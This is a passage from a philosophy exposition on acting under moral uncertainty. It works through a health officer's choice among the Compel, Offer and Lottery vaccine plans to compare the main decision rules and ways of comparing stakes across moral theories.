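*My Favourite Theory* is the rule of following the theory in which one has most credence. The officer has most credence in wellbeing, so under this rule she should choose Compel. *My Favourite Option* is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. Under this rule she should choose Lottery, which is best on both harm-avoidance and fairness and so has a 0.55 chance of being right, compared with 0.45 for Compel and none for Offer.

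*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, with each theory weighted by one's credence in it. The officer needs a common scale to compare the theories. Suppose that one death caused counts as much on the harm-avoidance theory as 20 deaths not prevented count on the wellbeing theory, and that each point of the gap between the districts counts as a tenth of a death. She might base these exchange rates on judgements that the theories share, though some philosophers doubt that any rate could be correct.

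| Plan | Wellbeing (0.45) | Harm-avoidance (0.30) | Fairness (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | 90 | −80 | −5 | 15.25 |
| Offer | 75 | −20 | −2 | 27.25 |
| Lottery | 40 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

For Offer, the calculation is (0.45 × 75) − (0.30 × 20) − (0.25 × 2) = 27.25. Offer wins although no theory ranks it first, because it never falls more than 20 points short of the best plan. Compel can fall 80 points short and Lottery 50.

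### Following the most probable theory

My Favourite Theory is simple, and it doesn't require us to say how much unfairness is as bad as a death. It also fits the behaviour of many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

Its results depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the officer notices that her wellbeing theory comes in two versions, which differ slightly over how to measure a good life, and gives each a credence of 0.225. Both versions favour Compel, so her confidence that Compel is best has not changed. But harm-avoidance, at 0.30, is now her favourite theory, so she has to switch to Lottery. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that a distinction with no bearing on the choice should not reverse it.

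Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, suggested counting two theories as one only if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism. The rest of her credence is spread over 98 views, with 0.01 in each, which all give priority to the worse off but differ on how much. If all 98 favour an equal distribution and utilitarianism favours an unequal one, under the rule she has to choose the unequal one, though she is 98 per cent sure that it is wrong.

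Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be a natural way to group theories, and the rule can adopt it. If they don't, the objection just assumes that people should do what is most likely to be right. This is a fair reply, but the officer could not use the rule until somebody had described the natural grouping.

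Gustafsson abandoned the rule because of what happens over a sequence of choices. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and are about to read a paper with a strong new argument for one of them, but you don't know which. Your credence in the theory it supports will rise to 0.6, and you will then choose between a safe option and a risky one.

| Option | Value on the theory the paper supports | Value on the other theory |
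|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5 | 1 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 |

If you follow My Favourite Theory, you will take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports. If the first theory is true, your credences imply a 60 per cent chance that the paper supports it, so on that theory your plan has an expected value of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. Always taking the safe option would give you 4. The sums are the same if the second theory is true. So you can tell before you open the paper that your plan is worse, on average, according to every theory you take seriously.

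The argument doesn't require comparing a unit of value on one theory with a unit on the other, so denying that such comparisons make sense doesn't answer it. Oddly, the stakes depend on what the paper argues, but Gustafsson has a longer example in which they don't. You could also commit to a plan in advance, but then you would have to ignore new moral evidence.

My Favourite Option leads to the same plan, because here the risky option is always more likely to be right. Gustafsson argues that the problem affects any rule that avoids comparing stakes across theories, unless the rule lets choices depend on options that are no longer available. He concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach even if its exchange rates are arbitrary, because someone who keeps the same rates throughout will never follow a plan that is worse on every theory.

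### Choosing the option most likely to be right

My Favourite Option at least does not depend on how we count theories. Compel has a 0.45 chance of being right however many versions of wellbeing the officer distinguishes, and Tracy can choose the equal distribution.

Choosing the option most likely to be right does depend on how one counts options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose the officer could run Lottery in two ways. In the first, the vaccine kills nobody but the districts' chances differ by 1 point. In the second, the chances are equal but there is a tiny risk that the vaccine kills someone. The first version is best on harm-avoidance, so it has a 0.30 chance of being right, and the second is best on fairness, so it has a 0.25 chance. Compel, at 0.45, is now the most likely to be right, so having two good lotteries instead of one forces the officer to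 switch to compulsion.

The rule can also make a person's choices cyclical. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories.

| Option | Theory 1 (0.33) | Theory 2 (0.33) | Theory 3 (0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A-minus | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula swaps A for B because B is better on theories 2 and 3. She then swaps B for C, which is better on theories 1 and 2, and C for A-minus, which is better on theories 1 and 3. Each swap is probably an improvement, but A-minus is worse than A on every theory.

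If Ursula saw the whole series coming, she could refuse the first swap, but she would have to break the rule to do so, because B is more likely than A to be right. Gustafsson says that MacAskill and his co-authors have since questioned how much examples of this kind prove.

### Why average over theories?

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who is 51 per cent confident that harming people is no worse than allowing them to come to harm. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Doing nothing would be slightly wrong if the view she favours is true, but acting would be gravely wrong if it is false. Both rules require her to act, which looks reckless. A defender of either rule can reply that "slightly" and "gravely" assume a common scale for comparing wrongness across moral views,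 so the example persuades only people who think such comparisons make sense.

MacAskill and Ord argue more generally that moral doubt should be treated like any other doubt. People can be uncertain about biology, history or arithmetic, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own decision rule. The same goes for necessary truths. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is.

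Someone may not know whether her doubt is moral or factual. Suppose she is sure that she shouldn't eat anything that is a person in the moral sense, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience or unsure which experiences matter. If factual doubt were relevant to how she should act and moral doubt were not, she might have good reason to spend a lot of money finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be bizarre.

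This argument is more convincing than the appeal to cases because it does not rely on a verdict about any single case. But it supports treating the two kinds of doubt alike only where a common scale exists. MacAskill and Ord accept this and recommend other methods where there is no common scale.

They also reject Jacob Ross's description of the problem as deciding which theory to accept for practical purposes. Susan should split her vial between the woman and the chimpanzee even though that is wrong on both views she takes seriously, so there is no theory she should accept. The officer is in the same position if she chooses Offer.

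### Caution about being wrong

A very cautious officer might look only at the worst score in each row of her table. She would then choose Lottery, whose worst score is 0, over Offer (−20) and Compel (−80). MacAskill and Ord don't settle how cautious one should be, but they require the same degree of caution for moral and factual doubt.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we are uncertain about the facts, we should choose the option with the highest average moral value, weighted by probability. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and another is certain to save 400. The gamble saves 500 people on average, but many people would choose the certain 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, there is less than a 3 per cent chance that always gambling would save fewer people than always playing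 safe. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily cautious people would therefore prefer the long series of gambles, and that this preference should guide each choice in the series.

The argument does not apply as easily to moral uncertainty. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many outbreaks, but the true moral theory is the same in all of them. If harm-avoidance is true, an officer who always chooses Compel will be badly wrong every time. So a cautious person has more reason to be cautious about which moral theory is true than about how independent outbreaks will turn out.

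Experiments give some reason to distrust people's reactions to such choices. Zhao cites a 1981 study in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two treatments. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving 600. A large majority preferred the certain 200. When the researchers described the same results as deaths, a large majority preferred the gamble. The participants were uncertain about facts, not morality, but wording could have a similar effect on choices under moral uncertainty. For example, Offer sounds sensible when described as the plan that no theory condemns strongly, but much less so when described as the plan that is certain to be wrong.

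Many people chose compromises in Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma. They may have been hedging between moral views, or they may have been weighing two values without any moral doubt. A participant could, for example, have been quite sure how many soldiers' lives were worth one civilian's. To tell hedging from weighing, researchers would have to ask participants how confident they were in each principle, and then vary that confidence and the stakes separately.

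### Does averaging demand too much?

In *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, Barry and Tomlin (2016) describe Sue, who lives comfortably and has just received $30,000. She is 99 per cent sure that she may spend it as she likes, but has a 1 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give it to people in poverty. She thinks that even on Singer's view, keeping the money would be only a minor wrong. Giving it away is permissible on both views, so if she ought to minimise the expected wrongness of what she does, even a small chance of a minor wrong requires her to give away all of it.

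The same rule can require something that is optional on every view the person takes seriously. In a variation on another of their cases, Sue has one free afternoon. On one view she ought to visit a friend in hospital, and on another she ought to visit a lonely stranger. On both views she may donate a kidney instead, but only because her body is her own. Since donating is the only option that is certainly permissible, the rule requires her to donate.

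MacAskill and Ord reply that people who reject Singer's argument usually think they have some reason to spend money on themselves or their families. If so, giving the money away gives up something that matters on their view, and Sue has to compare the stakes on the two views. MacAskill and Ord estimate that about $3,400 would do as much good as saving a child's life in a poor country. It would be wrong to let a child drown to save that sum, and probably still wrong if spending it gave the child only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. It is much less clear that it would be wrong if the chance were one in a hundred. They infer that failing to give is at least 10 times, but perhaps less than 100 times, as serious on Singer's view as giving is on the opposing view. Someone with a credence of 10 per cent in Singer's view should then give, and someone with a credence below 1 per cent may keep the money.

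They also think the objection counts the same consideration twice. If a moral view is too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, and it can't also be a reason to reject the rule for using credences. Barry and Tomlin disagree. On the view Sue finds most plausible, what matters is that she has a choice, and a rule that scores each option separately can't take that into account.

### Judging sets of options

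Barry and Tomlin therefore propose scoring whole sets of permitted options. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.4 in a strict view and 0.6 in a liberal one. On the strict view, only option A is permissible, while B is slightly wrong (−1) and C is very wrong (−20). On the liberal view, all three are permissible and having a choice is important, so a set containing only A scores −10 and a set of A and B scores −2. For the strict view, they take the average score of the options in the set.

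| Permitted set | Strict view (0.4) | Liberal view (0.6) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The set of A and B wins, so she may do either but must not do C. Barry and Tomlin think Sue would have a duty to give away some of the money and would be free to choose what to do with the rest.

This captures something that a list of separate scores leaves out. But adding harmless options should not make it more acceptable to allow a terrible one, and taking the average has that effect. A set that contains C and 19 harmless options averages only −1 on the strict view, although it permits her to do C.

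Kaczmarek and Lloyd raise a related objection in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. A trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you can stop it only by letting it crush your legs. Most people think that the sacrifice would be admirable but optional. If you maximise expected choiceworthiness, it is optional only if making the sacrifice and refraining score exactly the same. Otherwise you must do whichever scores higher, however confident you are that both are permissible. MacAskill and Ord suggest that several options might be acceptable, some more so than others, but they do not develop the idea.

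Kaczmarek and Lloyd distinguish a reason's *requiring* strength, which counts towards making an act obligatory, from its *justifying* strength, which counts towards making an act permissible. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.

| Option | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your legs | 0.5 | 10 |
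| Save the five | 5 | 5 |

On these figures, you may either keep your legs, because 10 is more than 5, or save the five, because 5 is more than 0.5.

One way to allow for moral doubt is to average the two strengths separately. Suppose that on a more demanding view the justifying strength of keeping your legs is only 0.5, with everything else unchanged. If your credence in that view is 0.2, the average is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 8.1, which is still more than 5, so the sacrifice remains optional. It becomes a duty only when your credence in the demanding view exceeds about 0.53. This method avoids the problem with averaging over sets, and it lets your freedom shrink gradually as your credence in the demanding view rises.

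These proposals make little difference to the vaccine case. Sue can choose whether to give up her own money, and you can choose whether to give up your own legs, but the officer is distributing public doses. Residents also have no reason to care whether she has a range of plans to choose from.

### Fanaticism

Averaging may also let a theory the officer hardly believes determine her choice. Suppose her credences are 0.64 in wellbeing, 0.01 in harm-avoidance and 0.35 in fairness, and that causing one death counts as much as failing to prevent *w* deaths.

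Compel: 55.85 − 0.04*w*

Offer: 47.3 − 0.01*w*

Lottery: 25.6

Compel wins if she ignores harm-avoidance, and also when *w* is 20. Offer wins when *w* is above 285, and Lottery wins once a death caused counts as more than 2,170 deaths not prevented. She would then prevent 50 fewer deaths than under Compel because of a theory that she is 99 per cent sure is false. This is *fanaticism*, letting a very improbable theory or outcome determine the choice because the stakes attached to it are enormous.

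If killing were infinitely bad on the harm-avoidance theory, any credence above zero in that theory would be enough to rule it out. MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that would mildly harm someone. He is 99 per cent sure that he should lie, but has a 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity. But he should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so he can't compare them.

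Doug can't avoid the problem by giving such theories no credence. A credence of exactly 0 means being sure that no evidence could ever change one's mind, and MacAskill and colleagues think it would be overconfident to dismiss Kant and Anscombe so completely. They suggest instead that Doug might assume that lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as on utilitarianism, and that saving a life has almost no value on the absolutist theory. If he gives this way of comparing the theories even a ninety-ninth of the credence that he gives absolutism, he should lie. This doesn't help the officer, whose problem arises with a finite weight of 2,171.

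A more direct remedy is to ignore tiny probabilities. If the officer disregards any theory with a credence below 2 per cent, she chooses Compel. But Lazar's objection to cut-offs applies here too. If she had a credence of 10 per cent in harm-avoidance, divided equally between ten versions, each version would fall below the cut-off and she would disregard them all. According to the encyclopedia, someone who always ignores small risks may also take so many that a disaster becomes likely.

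Another remedy is to bound the scale, for example by letting no plan score below −1,000 on any theory. Harm-avoidance, with a credence of 0.01, can then lower a plan's expected score by at most 10 points, and Compel has the highest expected score however large *w* is. The drawback, similar to that of a ceiling on the value of saving lives, is that when *w* is above 1,000, Compel and Offer both score −1,000 on harm-avoidance, so killing four people counts as no worse than killing one.

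There are also arguments that anyone with plausible views must accept some fanaticism. In one version from the encyclopedia, you can either benefit one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving each of them a slightly larger benefit. Everyone would prefer the second option, because it gives them the same chance of a larger benefit. But choosing it means giving up a certain good for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast one. The argument works equally well with any larger number of people.

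One way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that a prospect is better if everyone prefers it beforehand, as some people do when a cheap fuel is sure to kill one unknown person in a million. The argument also needs more assumptions to establish the general claim, because it is compatible with caring about average wellbeing on a bounded scale, which most people would not call fanatical.

Fanaticism also leads to strange preferences. Zhao describes a philanthropist who offers to toss a coin until it lands tails. He will pay to vaccinate one child if the first tails comes on the first toss, two children if it comes on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds half a child to the average, so without a limit the expected number is infinite. Someone who maximises the expected number must prefer this gamble to any guaranteed finite number of vaccinations, including the number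 it turns out to produce. She would therefore always regret learning the result, and the encyclopedia notes that people with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid information.

In practice, the number of children to vaccinate is limited. If it is about 8.4 million, the expected number vaccinated is only 12.5, so the gamble is barely better than vaccinating ten for certain. Many stakes that seem overwhelming may shrink in the same way when someone estimates them realistically.

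MacAskill and colleagues point out that fanaticism also arises when people are unsure about facts, such as whether there is an infinitely good heaven, so it is not a special reason to ignore moral doubt. That is true, but it does not settle what the officer should do. Every remedy so far has serious drawbacks. If a theory to which she gives 1 per cent credence reverses her decision, she should at least check where the weight of 2,170 came from, because she is unlikely to know it as precisely as the calculation requires. Some philosophers prefer to treat the theories as parties to a bargain, which can limit an improbable theory's influence however much is at stake if it is true.

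### When to find out more first

The officer might do better to think for longer before choosing. With her original credences and the 20-to-1 scale, suppose she could learn for certain which theory is true. If it is wellbeing, she will choose Compel and score 90. If it is harm-avoidance or fairness, she will choose Lottery and score 0. Her expected score is therefore 0.45 × 90 = 40.5. Without the information, her best plan is Offer, at 27.25. The information is worth

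40.5 − 27.25 = 13.25

on a scale where 1 is the value of preventing one death. If lives lost through delay matter equally on every theory, she should wait for the answer as long as waiting would cost no more than 13 lives. On the three theories as they stand, such deaths matter only if wellbeing is true, so she could accept up to 29 (13.25 ÷ 0.45). That larger figure is a good reminder of how crude her theories are, and she would be wise not to rely on it.

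MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to a foundation with $10 million to give away. It could buy 100,000 years of healthy human life by preventing malaria, or pay for campaigns to move hens out of cages. The foundation's leader is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, but if they do, she thinks the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years of healthy life. A 1 per cent chance of that is worth 38,000 years on average, less than the 100,000 from preventing malaria, so on her current beliefs she should fund malaria prevention. If she could first find out whether the hens' conditions matter, she would have a 1 per cent chance of learning that the campaigns would do 3.7 million years' worth more good. That chance is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices, and foundations rarely spend close to that much on moral questions.

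Real inquiry never leads to certainty, and information quickly loses value as it becomes less reliable. If studying the philosophical arguments would give the foundation's leader the right answer 90 per cent of the time, it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever she concluded.

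Suppose the officer can ask an ethics panel whether wellbeing is the true theory, and the panel gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. She should switch to Compel if it answers yes and to Lottery if it answers no. Its advice is worth 3.7 on her scale, compared with 13.25 for certainty. If the panel is right only 70 per cent of the time, Offer remains her best plan whatever it answers, so she should open the clinics without asking.

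## Comparing stakes across moral theories

Offer had the highest expected choiceworthiness when the officer assumed that causing one death is as serious on the harm-avoidance theory as failing to prevent 20 deaths is on the wellbeing theory. With another number she might have chosen another plan. Call that number *k*, and let each point of the gap between the districts' chances still count as a tenth of a death. With her credences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the expected scores are

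Compel: 39.25 − 1.2*k*

Offer: 33.25 − 0.3*k*

Lottery: 18

Compel wins if *k* is below about 6.7, Offer wins if *k* is between about 6.7 and 50.8, and Lottery wins if *k* is higher. The rate for fairness matters less. If *k* is 20, Offer wins unless each point of the gap counts as more than 1.95 deaths.

The officer couldn't work out *k* from more facts about the vaccine or from either theory. On the wellbeing theory, a death she causes is no worse than any other death, and on the harm-avoidance theory, a death she merely fails to prevent doesn't matter at all. Choosing *k* requires an *intertheoretic comparison*, a comparison of how much is at stake on one moral theory with how much is at stake on another. MacAskill and colleagues report that Derek Parfit considered the problem of making such comparisons "fatal" to any account of how to act under moral uncertainty. They disagree, and think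 the right method depends on how much information the theories provide.

### What each theory has to supply

Some theories only rank options. On Kant's theory, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the difference between murder and lying is larger than the difference between lying and failing to help.

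Other theories also supply differences in value between outcomes, which we can find from how the theories rank gambles. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that saving one person for certain is as good as an even chance of saving two people or nobody. Then saving the second person must add as much value as saving the first. More generally, a theory's ranking of gambles determines a numerical scale if the ranking meets certain conditions. One condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is continuity, which means that a forbidden option stays forbidden if its probabilities change very slightly. Kant's theory doesn't meet it.

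Even then, the scale has no natural unit. If we multiply all the wellbeing scores by 10, the wellbeing theory still recommends the same choices, including choices between gambles, but those scores now count for ten times as much in the officer's average. Similarly, we can describe the same warming as 10 degrees Celsius or 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

| What the theories supply | What the officer can do |
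|---|---|
| Rankings only | Use a voting rule, such as the Borda rule |
| Differences, but in unrelated units | Equalise the theories' ranges or variances, then average |
| Differences in a shared unit | Average the scores directly |

### Common ground between theories

In some cases the shared unit seems obvious. Someone unsure whether utilitarianism should count the welfare of humans only or of all sentient creatures can assume that a human life has the same value on both views. People also make such comparisons in ordinary speech, as when they say that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination.

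Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli tried to turn this into a general method by finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as the unit. But it is hard to say when a difference is the same. Sepielli once suggested that two theories share a unit wherever the differences in value between the options are in the same proportions on both. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Saving both is twice as good as saving one on utilitarianism, and also on a view that gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's years. Saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the first view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, so one unit of priority equals 9 units of utility. If they are both 64, saving one is still worth 9 on the first view but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the second,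 so one unit of priority equals about 17 units of utility. Because these results contradict each other, the method is inconsistent, and Sepielli has since abandoned it.

Christian Tarsney looks instead for kinds of reason the theories share. If beauty matters on two theories, we should presume that it matters equally on both. This can also lead to contradictions. Suppose one unit of pleasure is worth one unit of knowledge on one theory, one unit of knowledge is worth one unit of beauty on a second, and one unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. If each good has the same value on every theory, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that a person with these credences owes some explanation of why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes there is a default value to depart from, which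 a sceptic about comparisons denies.

The officer's theories have no common ground, because each contains only one consideration. She may still know how she would weigh the considerations if more than one mattered. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but is sure how to weigh them if both do. It seems reasonable for him to use that weighting to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement does. Similarly, if the officer is sure that, on a view that included both considerations, causing one death would be as bad as failing to prevent ten, she can set *k* at 10, and Offer wins.

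This is probably the most practical way for her to choose *k*, but she does not have to carry the rate over. She might think that killing would be even more serious if harm-avoidance were the whole of morality than it is on the mixed view. The method also does not help someone who is sure that two values would be incomparable even if both mattered.

Critics also object that natural comparisons let one theory swamp another. In Brian Hedden's example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Suppose a unit of happiness has the same value whether morality is about total or average happiness. The policy then has the higher expected choiceworthiness unless one is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that only the average matters. MacAskill and colleagues reply by again comparing moral doubt with factual doubt. Before the first atomic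 test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to think the end of the world would be less bad.

### One scale for every theory

MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons across theories are true because choiceworthiness is a real property that options have in different amounts, much as objects have mass. We can imagine a world in which every object has twice its actual mass, but the ratios between their masses are the same. Similarly, two moral theories could rank all options and gambles identically while twice as much was at stake on one of them.

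They illustrate this with Sophie, who used to think her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' but now thinks everyone's matters equally. She might have come to value her family's welfare less, as little as she had valued strangers', or to value strangers' welfare more, as much as she had valued her family's. She would make the same choices if she were certain of either view. But she could fittingly feel disappointed on the first view and newly connected to strangers on the second. And if she also has some credence in a rival to utilitarianism, the second view should influence her choices more than the first.

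This account explains what could make a comparison true, but not how to find the true one. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating each value of *k* as a different version of the theory and dividing one's credence among the versions. Suppose the officer divides her credence in harm-avoidance equally between a version with *k* = 10 and one with *k* = 30. Only the average affects her expected scores, so she should choose as if *k* were 20. But if she moves 1 per cent of that credence to a version with *k* = 5,000, the average rises to 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 69.8, and she should choose Lottery. She could easily be that unsure about *k*. The account also assumes that moral properties exist, which many philosophers deny.

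Ross proposed working backwards from what a person ought to do when in doubt. If the officer is sure that Offer is the right choice given her credences, *k* must be between 6.7 and 50.8. But she needed *k* to find out whether Offer was right. Sepielli proposed comparing wrongs on different theories by how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone for them. This measure depends too much on personality, since someone could be sure that an act was terrible and still be slow to blame anyone for it.

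### Equal range

If no comparison is correct, the officer still has to choose a plan. Ted Lockhart suggested treating every theory's best available option as equally good, and every theory's worst as equally bad. On each theory, the best option scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the others score in proportion. On wellbeing, for example, Offer is 35 deaths better than Lottery and Compel is 50 better, so Offer scores 70.

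| Plan | Wellbeing (0.45) | Harm-avoidance (0.30) | Fairness (0.25) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Offer | 70 | 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Lottery | 0 | 100 | 100 | 55 |

Offer wins by a wide margin, but the method implies exchange rates that no one has argued for. The plans differ by up to 50 net deaths on wellbeing, 4 deaths caused on harm-avoidance and 50 points on fairness. So one death caused counts as much as 12.5 deaths not prevented, and one point of the fairness gap counts as much as one death not prevented.

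Lockhart compared the method to giving every voter one vote, however strongly they feel. Sepielli replied that one can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that it is arbitrary to equate the best and worst options when one could equate the best and the average. MacAskill and colleagues agree that range can't show how theories compare. Suppose there are three possible worlds: an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals, each animal being worth half a human. These worlds are worth 0, 100 and 100 if only humans count, and 0, 100 and 500 if animals count too. Equal range rescales the second set to 0, 20 and 100, so recognising the value of animals would make human lives worth a fifth as much.

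They think a method of this kind is still reasonable when theories really are incomparable, since a person in doubt should not favour one theory in advance. But a theory's range depends only on its two extremes. Suppose someone has a little credence in an absolutist view that divides all acts into the permissible and the terribly wrong, and otherwise believes a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from saving 10 billion lives to condemning 10 billion people to agony. If she equalises the ranges over all conceivable options, telling a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as going from the top to the bottom of the utilitarian scale. She would then have to refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism was only one in 100 million.

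### Equal variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord recommend equalising variance instead. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, so it depends on every option and not just the best and worst. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and each theory's scores become

(score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

On the wellbeing theory, the mean is 68.3 and the standard deviation is about 20.9, so Compel scores (90 − 68.3) ÷ 20.9, or about 1.03.

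| Plan | Wellbeing (0.45) | Harm-avoidance (0.30) | Fairness (0.25) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | 1.03 | −1.37 | −1.30 | −0.27 |
| Offer | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Lottery | −1.35 | 0.98 | 1.14 | −0.03 |

With only three plans, equalising the variances hardly differs from equalising the ranges, and *k* is now about 12.3. The difference is larger for the absolutist, whose theory puts every act at one extreme or the other. Its variance is therefore large for its range, so equalising the variances shrinks the gap between lying and not lying.

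MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that equalizing variance is the right way to give theories equal influence. The first measures how far each theory is from one on which all options are equally good, since such a theory would have no influence on any choice. If we treat each theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, its distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so theories at the same distance have the same variance. The second argument supposes that we don't yet know how a person will divide her credence among theories. If she moves a tiny amount of credence to one theory, her choices will on average turn out slightly better according to that theory. Cotton-Barratt has proved that this improvement is the same size for every theory only if they all have the same variance.

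Both arguments are better than an appeal to fairness between theories. They show how to give theories equal influence, but not that theories should have equal influence in each decision. Suppose the gaps between the districts' chances were 0.5, 0.2 and 0 percentage points instead of 50, 20 and 0. Equal range and equal variance would still give the same scores, so a trivial unfairness would influence the officer's choice as much as a serious one. But on her fairness theory, a gap of half a point is much less serious than one of 50 points, and she can know that without comparing theories.

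### Which options to measure over

That problem arises because the officer measured each theory's spread over only her three plans. If she had measured it over all conceivable options, half a point would have been a tiny part of the range. Sepielli's criticisms of Lockhart also support the wider measure, which would let some decisions matter more than others on a given theory.

Another defect of the narrow measure is that an option nobody would choose can affect which of the others wins. Suppose there is a fourth plan, *Rush*, which would force an untested vaccine on one district. It would prevent a net 50 deaths, kill 40 people and leave a gap of 100 points. Rush is worse than Compel on all three theories, but including it widens the ranges for harm-avoidance and fairness, so the other plans' faults on those two theories count for less.

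| Plan | Average under equal range, with Rush included |
|---|---|
| Compel | 84.5 |
| Offer | 80.75 |
| Lottery | 55 |
| Rush | 9 |

Compel now beats Offer, and the same happens under equal variance. An adviser who wanted compulsory vaccination could therefore get it by adding a terrible plan to the list.

MacAskill and colleagues still tentatively prefer to measure over the available options. Nobody can list every conceivable option or work out where Offer would rank among them, so the officer cannot use the wide measure. She could compromise by measuring over the plans that a health officer might seriously consider in any epidemic. This would give small differences little weight and limit the effect of one bad proposal, but she would have to decide which plans to include.

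### When theories only rank

If the officer's theories only rank her options, MacAskill suggests treating the theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to her credences. He recommends the *Borda rule*. On each theory, an option's score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Its total score is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by her credence in that theory.

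| Plan | Wellbeing (0.45) | Harm-avoidance (0.30) | Fairness (0.25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | +2 | −2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | −2 | +2 | +2 | +0.2 |

Lottery wins. Offer scores 0 whatever her credences are, because it comes second on every theory and the rule takes no account of how close it is to first. In effect, the choice is between Compel and Lottery, and Compel would win if her credence in wellbeing rose above one half. At exactly one half all three plans would tie, although a cautious person might prefer Offer. MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties as the equivalent of being neutral about risk.

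The result changes if volunteers who knowingly accept the risk don't count as harmed. Offer and Lottery then both score +1 on harm-avoidance. The totals become −0.2 for Compel, +0.3 for Offer and −0.1 for Lottery, so Offer wins. It also wins if the officer rescales the tied scores to give harm-avoidance the same variance as the other theories, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend. She therefore has to be confident about who has really consented before she uses the rule.

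The rule is more attractive when some moral theory ranks a compromise first. For example, Julia is a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent of murder, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Moral theory | Julia's credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
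| A deontological theory | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, even though conviction is the worst option on theories with a combined credence of 0.65. On the Borda rule, the retrial scores +0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. The retrial seems the right choice, since she is certain it is at least second best.

Many voting theorists prefer rules that elect any option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The retrial would win under those rules too. But every such rule, unlike the Borda rule, can switch to an option that is worse on a moral view when credence in that view rises. MacAskill and colleagues describe a commander who is choosing how to get aid through enemy territory and has credence in five moral views. Under one such rule, she should give her soldiers heavier weapons. After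 hearing good arguments for the view most opposed to killing civilians, she raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The same rule now implies that she should bomb an ammunition factory, which is worse on that view than the heavier weapons.

Like My Favourite Option, the Borda rule depends on how people count options. Suppose someone could stop the runaway train by either throwing the switch or pushing the stranger, and has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in each of two Kantian views.

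| Option | Score with one way to switch | Score with two ways to switch |
|---|---|---|
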